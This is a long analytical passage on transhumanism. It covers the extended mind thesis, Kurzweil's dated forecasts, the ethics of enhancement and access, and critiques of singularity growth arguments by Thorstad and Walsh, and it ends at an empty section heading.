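Good and Bostrom treat the superintelligent machine as separate from the people who build it, and much of the danger they describe depends on that separation. Many transhumanists hope instead that people will join their minds to the machines and become more intelligent along with them. They see this as the next stage in extending the mind, which people have done since they first learned to speak and write. Someone who does long division on paper, keeps appointments in a phone and follows a satellite map is already thinking partly with equipment. On this view, better equipment would greatly increase how much people can think without replacing them with something else.

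*The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (Ross, 2020), a critical study, opens with everyday examples: people drink coffee to stay alert, replace worn-out joints with ceramic ones, and rely on smartphones to remember things. These examples alone do little to show that technology extends the mind. Nobody thinks a new hip is part of the mind, and a phone might be only a tool that a mind uses, as a carpenter uses a hammer. The transhumanist case is much stronger if some tools are parts of the mind. The best-known argument for that claim comes from two philosophers of mind who were not writing about the singularity.

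### The extended mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. The player can rotate a shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite psychologists' measurements in which a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 100 on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button. Players often press the button before they know whether a shape will fit, because seeing it turned helps them find out. Pressing the button is therefore part of judging the shape as well as moving it.

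A future player might have a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. But the button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull. An opponent cannot simply appeal to that difference, because the dispute is about whether it matters. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if a process outside the head would clearly count as thinking were it inside, then it is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers now call this the *parity principle*.

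One objection to the idea of an extended mind is that real thinking is portable: a person always has a brain but can leave a calculator at home. Clark and Chalmers accept that the intuition has some force, but they think it shows only that the connection to a tool has to be reliable. Brains also fail at times, such as when people are asleep or drunk, and an engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt can rely on it about as much as he needs to.

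So far, the argument covers only mental processes, and a critic could accept it while insisting that beliefs stay in the head. The second half of the paper extends the argument to beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, since people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and goes to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

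Otto's walk can be explained equally well by saying he believes only that the address is in his notebook, but this would add a step about the notebook to the explanation of nearly everything he does. Nobody explains Inga's actions by her beliefs about her memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto whose body and brain are exactly like his, but who has 51st Street written in his notebook and walks there instead. If beliefs explain such actions, the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

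They do not think that everything a person can look up is a belief. Otto's case has four features:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are sure that the first three matter but less sure about the fourth, since people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them. A guidebook consulted once fails the test. They expect that the internet would usually fail too, except for someone unusually trusting and skilled with computers, though some files on a person's own computer might pass. Another person could also pass, so in a very close couple, one partner might store some of the other's beliefs.

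If the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs, and his beliefs are part of who he is, then Otto extends beyond his skin. Clark and Chalmers accept this, and add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. They also suggest that language, which let people spread their thinking into the world, may have contributed as much as any change inside the brain to the fast growth of human intellectual achievement in recent evolutionary time. A transhumanist can see this growth as a small intelligence explosion in which people became more capable along with their tools, and so as a precedent for the singularity.

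According to a footnote, the two authors are listed in order of how strongly they believed the thesis, so Chalmers was the less convinced. Critics deny that the notebook plays the same role as a memory, and their reasons are directly relevant to whether a greatly extended person would still be the same person.

### Natural-born cyborgs

Clark took the idea further in Edge's *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, a short essay from 2001. He had no implants and did not even wear glasses, but he thought he was gradually becoming a cyborg, in the sense that his mind was spread across his brain and his electronic equipment. He called such beings "human-technology symbionts". Ray Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI, republished the essay that year under the title *Natural Born Cyborgs*, so readers interested in the singularity could also read about the extended mind there.

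In the book that followed in 2003, Clark extended the claim to the whole species. First Things' *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, a discussion of the book in a religious journal, quotes his view that human minds have never been confined to the head, at least since people first used meaningful words. In his view, texts, computers and software only speed up an old process. If Clark is right, people who object to merging with machines because it would be unnatural have misunderstood human nature. This doesn't show that every merger would be good for people, since people have long used harmful things such as lead pipes and cigarettes.

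Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, is a harder case than a notebook. In an interview quoted by the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes, Clark predicts that people will soon routinely extend their minds with personalised AI, and says that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. The four features of Otto's case show how demanding that condition is. An assistant that stores a person's own notes and is always at hand could meet it. A fresh answer from a chatbot cannot have the fourth feature, because the user has never seen it before, and a sensible user will not accept it automatically either. It is therefore hard to say that the user already believed it. The user might still be thinking with the chatbot, as the Tetris player thinks with the button, since the argument about processes does not require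 a stored belief.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether an AI system could itself have an extended mind. They collected 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, and cut them into passages. When a user asked a question, an app found the passages closest to it in meaning and added them to the instructions for a language model, which answered in Clark's manner. They called the result Digital Andy. When asked who Otto is, the model explained the Germanic origin of the name if it had only a general instruction to be helpful, but identified the man with the notebook if it also had the passages.

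The parallel with Otto seems close, since both draw on a store of text outside the network that does the thinking. But the same model could often answer without the passages if it was told to imitate Clark, presumably because his work was in its training data. The researchers decided that this did not matter much, since Inga could use a notebook even for things she remembers. They were more troubled by what starts the search. Otto looks in his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, whereas the app searched the database and then called the model. They concluded that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system, although not all three thought this problem decisive. A model that starts its own searches would be a stronger candidate.

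The same test matters for people who hope to merge with AI. Clark's own version of the thesis, as quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, describes the living organism as the core of the system and "currently the most active element", which leaves room for change. The paper goes on to describe an arrangement in which a machine is at the centre and uses people as resources. A person who consults an assistant a hundred times a day is still at the centre if they decide what to ask and what to do with the answers. If a superhuman system made those decisions and consulted the person now and then, the two might still count as one thinking system under the parity principle, but it would no longer be obvious that the mind was the person's. The history of writing and calculators is good evidence that people can absorb tools less capable than themselves at setting goals, but much weaker evidence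 about what would happen if they joined with something more capable.

### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Unlike Clark, Kurzweil predicts when this will happen, and he derives his dates from what he calls the *law of accelerating returns*. According to this law, each stage of a technology provides the tools for the next, so progress is exponential. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, so its growth follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. Vacuum tubes, for example, stopped getting faster and cheaper, and transistors replaced them. Kurzweil thinks that when one method levels off, the pressure to find another is strong enough for the separate S-curves to join into one smooth exponential.

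He also argues that success attracts money, which speeds up invention as well as buying more chips. The rate of growth itself therefore keeps rising, which he calls double exponential growth. If the money only bought more chips, the total would still grow exponentially, just at a higher rate. Double exponential curves belong to Ord's middle class, so they never become infinite. Kurzweil accepts this and says that his singularity only looks infinite from a limited perspective.

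The weak point in Kurzweil's argument is the assumption that a new method will always arrive in time. He counts five methods in computing up to 2005, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits, and those are few cases to base a law on.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes enough forecasts with dates that readers can partly check them. Kurzweil estimated that matching a human brain would take about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and several of his dates depend on that figure.

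| Forecast of 2005 | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer has the computing power of a human brain | 2010 | Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys the same power | About 2020 | Missed by a factor of more than 200 at ordinary precision |
| Integrated circuits slow down and a new technology, most likely nanotubes, replaces them | About 2020 | Computers still run on silicon integrated circuits |
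| Microscopic robots scan the brain from inside | 2020s | Nobody has done it |
| Brain scanning leads to an effective model of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Missed |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due; models have passed short versions |

The second row uses a popular graphics card from late 2020, Nvidia's RTX 3080, which cost $699 and did about 30 trillion calculations a second. That is about 43 trillion for $1,000, while Kurzweil forecast 10,000 trillion. The card could do more with the rougher arithmetic that AI programs tolerate, but not enough to match the forecast. Kurzweil's forecast would also be closer to correct with a lower estimate of the brain's power, and such estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

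The forecasts about the brain have done worst. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is not yet a working model. Kurzweil thought that understanding the human brain was the best way to build machine intelligence, but engineers built capable language models mainly by training large networks on text, without first understanding the brain.

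In the *Turing test*, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that when they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges took it for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has a bet, running until 2029, on a much harder version with two-hour interviews. His date for the Turing test now looks much more plausible than most people would have thought in 2005.

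Kurzweil's forecasts about supercomputers were fairly accurate, and his forecast about conversation may prove accurate too. He has done badly on looking inside brains and copying what they do, the forecasts that matter most to the transhumanist hope of merging with machines. Intelligent machines could therefore arrive on his schedule even if people have no way to merge with them.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his main dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots will connect people's brains to computers over the internet, and that by 2045 people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. He describes the change as gradual, with the nonbiological part of each person's thinking growing until it makes up nearly all of it. He thinks a person can survive this change because a person is a pattern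 rather than a particular set of molecules.

### Extended minds as a route to AI+

Chalmers counts technologically extended human minds among the possible routes to AI+. This fits his behavioural measure of intelligence. If a person with built-in computing outperforms every unaided human, how much of the processing happens in neurons matters little to the argument. He also considers this one of the safer routes.

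It is less clear that extended people could reach superintelligence. The technological part of their minds is extendible in Chalmers's sense, since engineers can keep improving it, but the brain is not. Suppose the brain does a tenth of the work at its old speed, and technology does the rest a hundred times faster than before. The whole task then goes about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast technology would make it only ten times faster, because the brain's share would still take as long. To go faster than that, people would have to give the brain a smaller share of the work. Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to do without the biological core entirely in the long run. That would be uploading, and the comparison with Otto's notebook is much less reassuring in that case because Otto still had his brain.

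### What transhumanists value

The ethical side of transhumanism is about what people should be free to become, so it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's dates. Ross quotes Bostrom's description of transhumanism as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. Bostrom defines a *posthuman* as a being with at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, intellect or emotion) far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The word can mislead because some environmental philosophers use "posthumanism" for the nearly opposite project of seeing humans as one part of nature among others.

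Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* (2003) argues that transhumanism's central value is the opportunity to explore ways of living not yet open to humans. He compares the range of lives open to humans with the smaller range open to chimpanzees, and suggests that the human range may also be a small part of what is possible. He supports this with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value, on which something is good for you if you would want to want it, were you fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. People cannot yet become fully acquainted with posthuman life, so some of what they would value most may be beyond their reach. This is a reason to explore and keep options open, but it does not show that the unknown lives are good, and by the same reasoning some of them might be terrible. Bostrom therefore makes global security a condition of the project, along with technological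 progress and wide access.

Most transhumanists also defend *morphological freedom*, the right to alter one's own body and mind. Sandberg, who surveyed the growth models, argues that it follows from older rights. If people have a right to live and to pursue happiness, and a right to their own bodies, they should be free to change those bodies in pursuit of a better life. This is a negative right, so others may not prevent a person from changing or force them to change, but they need not pay for it. It therefore protects people who refuse enhancement as much as people who want it.

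It gives less guidance about children, who have not chosen anything. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited the genes of embryos to protect them from HIV, and twins were born. Ross takes this as a sign that transhumanism has arrived and reports that the edit also enhanced the twins' brains. The claim about their brains goes beyond the evidence, which comes from studies of the same gene in mice and in other people, not from tests of the twins. But the case shows that parents and doctors could make such decisions for children long before anybody can upload a mind.

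Transhumanists regard death from ageing as a great harm that medicine should try to end. They argue that death is bad for people when it deprives them of a life they would have enjoyed, and that a healthy person of ninety can lose such a life just as a person of thirty can. Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) describes a kingdom that sends thousands of people every day to be eaten by a dragon. Its wise men say that the dragon gives life meaning. Engineers eventually build a missile that kills it, and everyone then regrets not having started sooner. Even without ageing, people would still die from accidents and infections. If everyone's risk of death were a constant one in a thousand each year, the average life would last about a thousand years.

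Ross objects that death, ignorance and suffering are what make a life human, and that transhumanists are therefore trying to abolish the human condition rather than improve it. He may be right that these limits have been part of the human condition, but so was infant mortality for most of history, and that did not make it valuable. Transhumanists can therefore ask for a separate reason to keep the limits. The better reasons concern particular goods that seem to depend on a limit, such as courage in the face of danger or the urgency of a career that must end. Transhumanists can answer that people who value those goods may keep the limits, though one person's choice to live for centuries could affect other people's chances of getting a job or a house.

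### Who would get the enhancements

Ross doubts that technologies developed under capitalism would ever reach everybody equally. Bostrom shares the concern enough to make wide access one of his basic conditions. He thinks everyone should ideally have the opportunity to become posthuman, and that it would be a serious loss if only a small elite did.

Whether unequal access is unfair depends partly on the kind of benefit. Some advantages are *positional*, meaning that they help a person only by putting that person ahead of others. Bostrom's example is height. Tall men may do better in some careers, but nobody would gain if everybody grew by five centimetres. Governments have little reason to subsidise such an enhancement and might discourage it. Better health, however, is worth having even if everybody has it, and greater intelligence may also help other people through inventions or better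 decisions. For benefits like these, transhumanists usually respond to inequality by proposing to spread the benefit, with public funding if necessary, rather than forbid it. Phones became cheap within a generation, and transhumanists often expect enhancements to do the same. That expectation is weakest for an enhancement that improves the ability to earn and invent, since early users could use their lead to buy the next version before others had the first.

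The extended mind thesis raises a problem that the usual debate about enhancement tends to miss. A drug or an edited gene belongs to the person once it is in the body, but an AI assistant usually belongs to a company. If the assistant holds some of the user's memories and does part of the user's thinking, raising its price, changing how it answers or shutting it down could be more like injuring the user than ending a service. Clark and Chalmers's remark about interfering with someone's surroundings would apply fully to such changes. People who accept their argument therefore have reason to seek strong rights over these tools before seeking more powerful ones.

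### Two objections and the transhumanist replies

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he bases this position on *species-relativism*, the view that experiences and ways of life that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. Human friendships, sports and works of art are valuable to beings with roughly human abilities, but someone far more intelligent than any human might find them dull, much as an adult finds a toddler's games. Agar argues that humans have good reason to care about the things radical enhancement would make them stop caring about, and that the promise of other goods, which they cannot yet appreciate, does not make up for the loss. He does not claim that posthuman lives would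 be bad for posthumans.

Bostrom replies in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) that a small child cannot understand most of what adults value and will lose interest in most of its toys, yet growing up is not a misfortune for the child. So being unable to appreciate a future good now is not a sufficient reason to refuse it. Bostrom also expects people to change gradually, keeping their projects and friendships, whereas Agar's argument is most persuasive if one imagines the beginning and the end side by side.

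The comparison with childhood answers the claim that nobody should give up present values for unfamiliar ones, but it does not fully answer Agar. Children grow up among adults who have made the same change and can report that it is worth making, but nobody can yet report on posthuman life. An adult who declines enhancement also still has a normal human life, which a child who never grew up would miss. Gradual change helps only if people can stop or go back when they dislike the result, and competition with others who continue might make that difficult. Agar's argument is therefore a good reason for caution about large, irreversible steps, but a weaker reason for a permanent limit.

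The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a different objection, based on equality. In 2004 he called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world, and Ross groups him with the bioethicist Leon Kass and the activist Bill McKibben as "bioconservatives". People differ in intelligence, strength and beauty, but societies that believe in equal rights suppose that all humans share some essence that matters more than these differences. Fukuyama asks what rights people would claim if they turned themselves into superior beings, and what rights would be left for everybody else.

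Bostrom answers that equal rights have never depended on equal ability. A brilliant scientist and a person with a severe learning disability already have the same basic rights, and societies could agree on this without biologists first finding a shared essence. He thinks that posthumans and unenhanced humans could both have dignity, and that the better lesson of history is to extend equal status to more kinds of people instead of preventing new kinds from existing. This is a good answer to the question of what rights people *should* have, but it is less reassuring about what *would* happen, which Fukuyama is also asking. Present differences in ability are small enough that no group can safely ignore all the others, and nobody knows whether equal rights would survive if one group no longer needed the cooperation of the rest.

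### Transhumanists who disagree about the singularity

Kurzweil is the most prominent of the transhumanists who welcome a singularity. He sees the merger of people with their technology as the fifth of six stages in the history of the universe, after which intelligence will spread through space. He accepts that AI could be dangerous, but he expects machines to develop within human society and reflect its values, so he thinks the best protection is to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in that society. If the orthogonality thesis is correct, his view is much too optimistic about machines that develop separately from people, though it is more reasonable if the first superhuman minds are enhanced human ones.

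Other transhumanists fear the singularity. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles for people who wanted to bring it about, and helped to found an institute to hasten it. Within months he began to doubt that great intelligence would make a machine benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making AI safe. Bostrom, whom Ross treats as the leading transhumanist philosopher, wrote the best-known argument that superintelligence could destroy humanity. This fear is consistent with transhumanism, because somebody who hopes that people will live for a thousand years and explore new forms of life has more to lose from human extinction than somebody who expects an ordinary future. The same hope also makes delay harmful, since everyone who dies in the meantime misses that future. Transhumanists disagree about how to balance this harm against the risk of extinction.

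A third group of transhumanists has goals that hardly depend on a singularity. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey wants to keep human bodies alive by repeatedly repairing the damage of ageing, whereas Kurzweil expects people eventually to leave their bodies for a digital existence. The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering through genetic engineering. Superintelligent machines might speed up de Grey's and Pearce's projects, but medical researchers could in principle complete both without an intelligence explosion. The arguments about morphological freedom, ageing and fair access also apply to these projects, as do Agar's and Fukuyama's objections if the changes are large enough.

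## The objection that the growth claims lack support

For a singularity to happen, machine intelligence would have to keep growing very fast until it was far beyond the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reason to expect this. Other critics deny that "general intelligence" is a clear idea, or that machines will have it any time soon. Thorstad accepts the idea for the sake of argument, and accepts that machines may come close to human intelligence, so his objection could still hold if human-level AI arrived.

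He disputes *sustained* accelerating growth, whether exponential or hyperbolic. "Sustained" here refers more to how far the growth goes than to how long it lasts. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who defend the singularity, require machines between a hundred and a thousand times as intelligent as a person, and the gap between human and mouse that Chalmers uses as a standard is presumably at least as wide. In the comments on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, one reader asked why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough. They would be if intelligence rose far enough in that time. Growth that stopped short of that would be more like the rise in world population since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history.

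### A hyperbolic trend that broke

Population is also Thorstad's example of how accelerating growth can end. He uses the hyperbolic curve that von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in 1960. They fitted it to 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Their formula gives a population of very nearly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026, so the population doubles each time half the remaining years pass.

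The formula gives about 2.7 billion people for 1960, when the actual population was about 3 billion. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, but the actual population began to fall behind it around 1993. It gives 26 billion for 2020, more than three times the true figure. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

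So a good fit to 2,000 years of data, followed by three decades of fairly good predictions, was a poor guide to the next three decades. But the reason the trend broke may not apply to AI. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. More people have more ideas, and the resulting technology supports more people. That loop failed when richer and better educated families chose to have fewer children. A company that earns money from AI can spend it on more AI, and this loop has no obvious equivalent of falling birth rates. The example is therefore a strong warning against extending a curve just because it has fitted so far, but weaker evidence that a feedback loop in AI would break too.

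### The burden of proof

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. His argument needs the premise that a singularity is improbable in this sense, since a lack of evidence alone does not make a claim improbable. If the premise is right, a few suggestive considerations are not enough, and people should think a singularity unlikely until its defenders produce much more evidence.

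The initial probability of such growth depends on what one compares it with. Hardly any technology has grown hyperbolically for long. But a commenter on *Summary* pointed to a 2020 study by David Roodman suggesting that the world economy has done so over the long run, and did not think it extraordinary to expect this to continue. AI researchers do not seem to consider the idea wildly improbable either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a survey in which their median estimate was a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

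The survey records opinions, and economic growth may depart from its past trend, as population growth did. Still, someone who starts with a probability of 20 percent needs much less persuading than someone who starts with one in a million, and Thorstad does not show which of them is right. He is clearly right that defenders must argue for sustained growth instead of assuming it, but his case must rest mostly on his other four reasons.

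### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, but the rest take longer and longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

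His most relevant case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad expects AI research to become less productive too, whether people or machines do it, because the easy discoveries run out. Even small falls in productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

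The semiconductor figures support his conclusion less well than they first seem to. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each took roughly 14 percent more research than the one before. Suppose the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and doubling the chips' capacity had doubled the number of researchers. Each doubling would have needed 14 percent more work but had twice as many workers, so it would have taken about 57 percent as long as the last. If the first took two years, the second would have taken about 14 months and the third about 8. The infinite series would have added up to less than five years, so growth would have been hyperbolic even though ideas were getting harder to find.

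Economists express the same point in an equation, which Ord sets out in the same paper:

rate of progress = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower the more researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is positive and is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed, progress is slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect. But if the labour comes from AI, and A measures how efficiently AI uses its computers, then L is proportional to A. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a similar threshold. Growth accelerates when returns to research are above one, settles at a constant rate when they equal one, and slows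 down when they are below one.

Falling research productivity therefore does not by itself refute the growth claims. Thorstad does not claim that it does, and he points out that some models of explosive growth already include it. It becomes a serious obstacle if machines add less to research than the growing difficulty takes away. Nobody has settled whether this is the case for AI software. The Google DeepMind researchers call the evidence inconclusive, though they think people should prepare for hyperbolic growth. The semiconductor example also assumes that research needs only more researchers, but chipmakers need factories as well.

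### Bottlenecks and physical limits

One slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth. The algorithm can then become at most ten times faster, because the last tenth still takes as long as before. In AI, the slow steps might include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. Software might be another if search methods and neural networks are already close to the best possible, but Thorstad gives no evidence that they are.

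This argument limits how fast progress can go, not how far. Suppose that capabilities double every two years when people do the research, and that AI makes the whole process ten times faster but can never speed it up further. Capabilities would then double five times a year and rise about a thousandfold in two years. That growth is exponential, so the bottleneck would have prevented a hyperbolic explosion, but progress would still be very fast. Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but his example supports only the claim that it would slow one down. The size of the slow part matters a great deal. If it were half the work instead of a tenth, AI could at most double the speed of research.

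Physical limits could stop growth altogether, and Thorstad again uses Moore's law as his example. Packing more transistors into the same area means pushing more energy through it, and beyond a certain point the chip overheats. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects begin to interfere. New factories also cost billions of dollars. In 2024, Thorstad reported that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade and that most of the others thought it already had.

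The AI researcher Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adds mathematical limits. Ordinary computers cannot solve some problems at all, and other problems grow harder so quickly with size that faster machines barely help. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can increase n by only about ten in the same time. Walsh admits that in practice AI systems handle many such problems with good approximations. People also rely on approximations, and a machine that approximated much better than they do could far surpass them even if it could not solve the unsolvable problems.

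Everyone in this dispute agrees that growth must stop somewhere, so the question is where. Ord treats hyperbolic growth as a possible early part of an S-shaped curve, and notes that if the plateau is high enough, growth might be hyperbolic only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capabilities. The width of a transistor is relevant to one way of making faster computers, but it is very weak evidence about the greatest possible intelligence. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is either near the limit or far below it. His view fairly reflects how little anyone knows, which counts against confidence on both sides.

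### More computing and more intelligence

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, computing power rose exponentially over time while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He says anyone who believes this should explain what sort of intelligence they mean, and why an increase of that sort would give a machine the powers that Bostrom describes.

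Some of this evidence depends on the choice of scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. Walsh, who is skeptical of the singularity, agrees that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how it is measured. Thorstad replies that people who dislike these measures should propose better ones, and in 2024 he thought nobody had.

For research, the amount of work a machine can do may be a better measure than its score on a test. Twice as much hardware might add only a few points to a program's chess rating, but it can run twice as many copies of the program. If the program is a competent researcher, that doubles the number of researchers without making any of them more intelligent. Research labour could then grow in proportion to computing power while intelligence, on Thorstad's kind of measure, rose slowly. Ord notes that such a model describes an explosion of labour rather than of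 intelligence. But a very large number of competent researchers might also find ways to make their successors more intelligent.

Whether copies would be so useful is disputed. In a 2025 forum post, *rebooting the singularity*, a co-author of Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, presented the paper they had written in reply to Thorstad and other critics. One reader objected that identical programs would not bring the different ideas and training that human colleagues do. The co-author responded with the example of copying Ava, an excellent engineer at a leading AI company. The co-author argued that the copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that hired ordinary engineers instead would find each new recruit a little less able than the last. The reader replied that a few extra Avas would help, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of her blind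 spots and nobody to notice them.

Both have a point. The objection amounts to a lower λ in the economists' equation, which makes hyperbolic growth harder to reach but does not rule it out. Programs could also differ more than the copies of Ava do, if their owners trained them differently. Thorstad's evidence is therefore good reason to doubt that a thousand times more computing makes a machine a thousand times more intelligent, but it is weaker evidence about how much research the machine could do.

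### Chalmers's example and Bostrom's history

Thorstad then asks whether the two best-known philosophical arguments for a singularity overcome his reasons for doubt. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is the gap between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this single case comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful.

He also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. Chalmers could drop the word "intelligence" and speak only of design ability, as he does elsewhere. But the thesis would then require Turing's machine to be good at designing machines, and it was not. It is also unclear whether Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person. These criticisms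 are convincing, and they leave the proportionality thesis without its main piece of evidence, although it could still be true.

Bostrom gives more detailed reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, which Thorstad divides into groups. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but too weak. Engineers could probably improve the first emulated brain quickly, give a program a whole library to read, or buy it more hardware, but he sees no reason to think that any of these would carry a machine all the way to superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, and they have taken us only so far. Other reasons, such as the suggestion that one clever insight about software might be enough, seem to him to restate the hope they are meant to support.

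Thorstad's most important criticism is about Moore's law. Bostrom uses the law to support his assumption that constant effort keeps doubling a system's intelligence. Thorstad answers that the effort rose eighteenfold and that intelligence did not double whenever hardware did. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, for hardware and even more for intelligence.

He is right that the effort was not constant, but his conclusion about hardware does not follow. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, not one more doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, but a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. This fall is slightly less steep than Bostrom assumed, but it still produces a hyperbolic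 curve in his equation.

Thorstad's argument about intelligence is stronger. If intelligence rose only linearly while research effort rose eighteenfold, each unit of intelligence did become harder to gain, and growth in Bostrom's model would then be slower than exponential. The outcome depends on whether a machine's contribution to research rises with its intelligence, measured in this way, or with the number of copies its owners can run. Bostrom's appeal to Moore's law does not settle this, so it gives his growth claim less support than he assumes.

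### Walsh's doubts about self-improvement

Walsh's support is useful to Thorstad because Walsh does not doubt that AI will surpass people. In 2016 he expected it to do so within 30 or 40 years, but he thought we might have to program much of the progress "painfully ourselves".

He first argues that faster chips do not by themselves make a machine more intelligent, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still not play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence from Moore's law alone, but it is weaker against Chalmers and Bostrom, who are talking about machines that can already do research. A competent scientist who thought a thousand times faster would do nearly three years' thinking in a day, though experiments would take as long as before.

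Walsh also asks why the human level should be a turning point. Human intelligence is only part of a wide range that starts at least as low as cockroaches, and science has often shown people to be less special than they supposed. Defenders answer that people are the only animals able to design intelligent machines. Walsh replies that this assumes people are intelligent enough to start an intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute. The reply is fair, but the human level still matters because people do most AI research at present. A machine that matched them at it could add greatly to the supply of researchers, whether or not an explosion followed.

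One of the strongest arguments, in Walsh's view, is that being good at a task differs from being able to *get better* at it. A program may learn to recognise speech extremely well but be no use for improving the method it learned by. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general. Average intelligence test scores rose during the twentieth century, but only slowly.

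Walsh added in 2016 that deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had not improved itself and that human designers had made every advance. This is no longer quite true. Ord lists cases in which AI systems have found a faster way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in training neural networks, and have written code for new AI systems, though he calls these minor examples of partial automation. Walsh's distinction still applies to systems with uneven abilities, which might be brilliant at mathematics but poor at choosing which experiments to run. It would not apply to a machine that equalled people at everything, because people can improve learning methods.

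### Slow adoption

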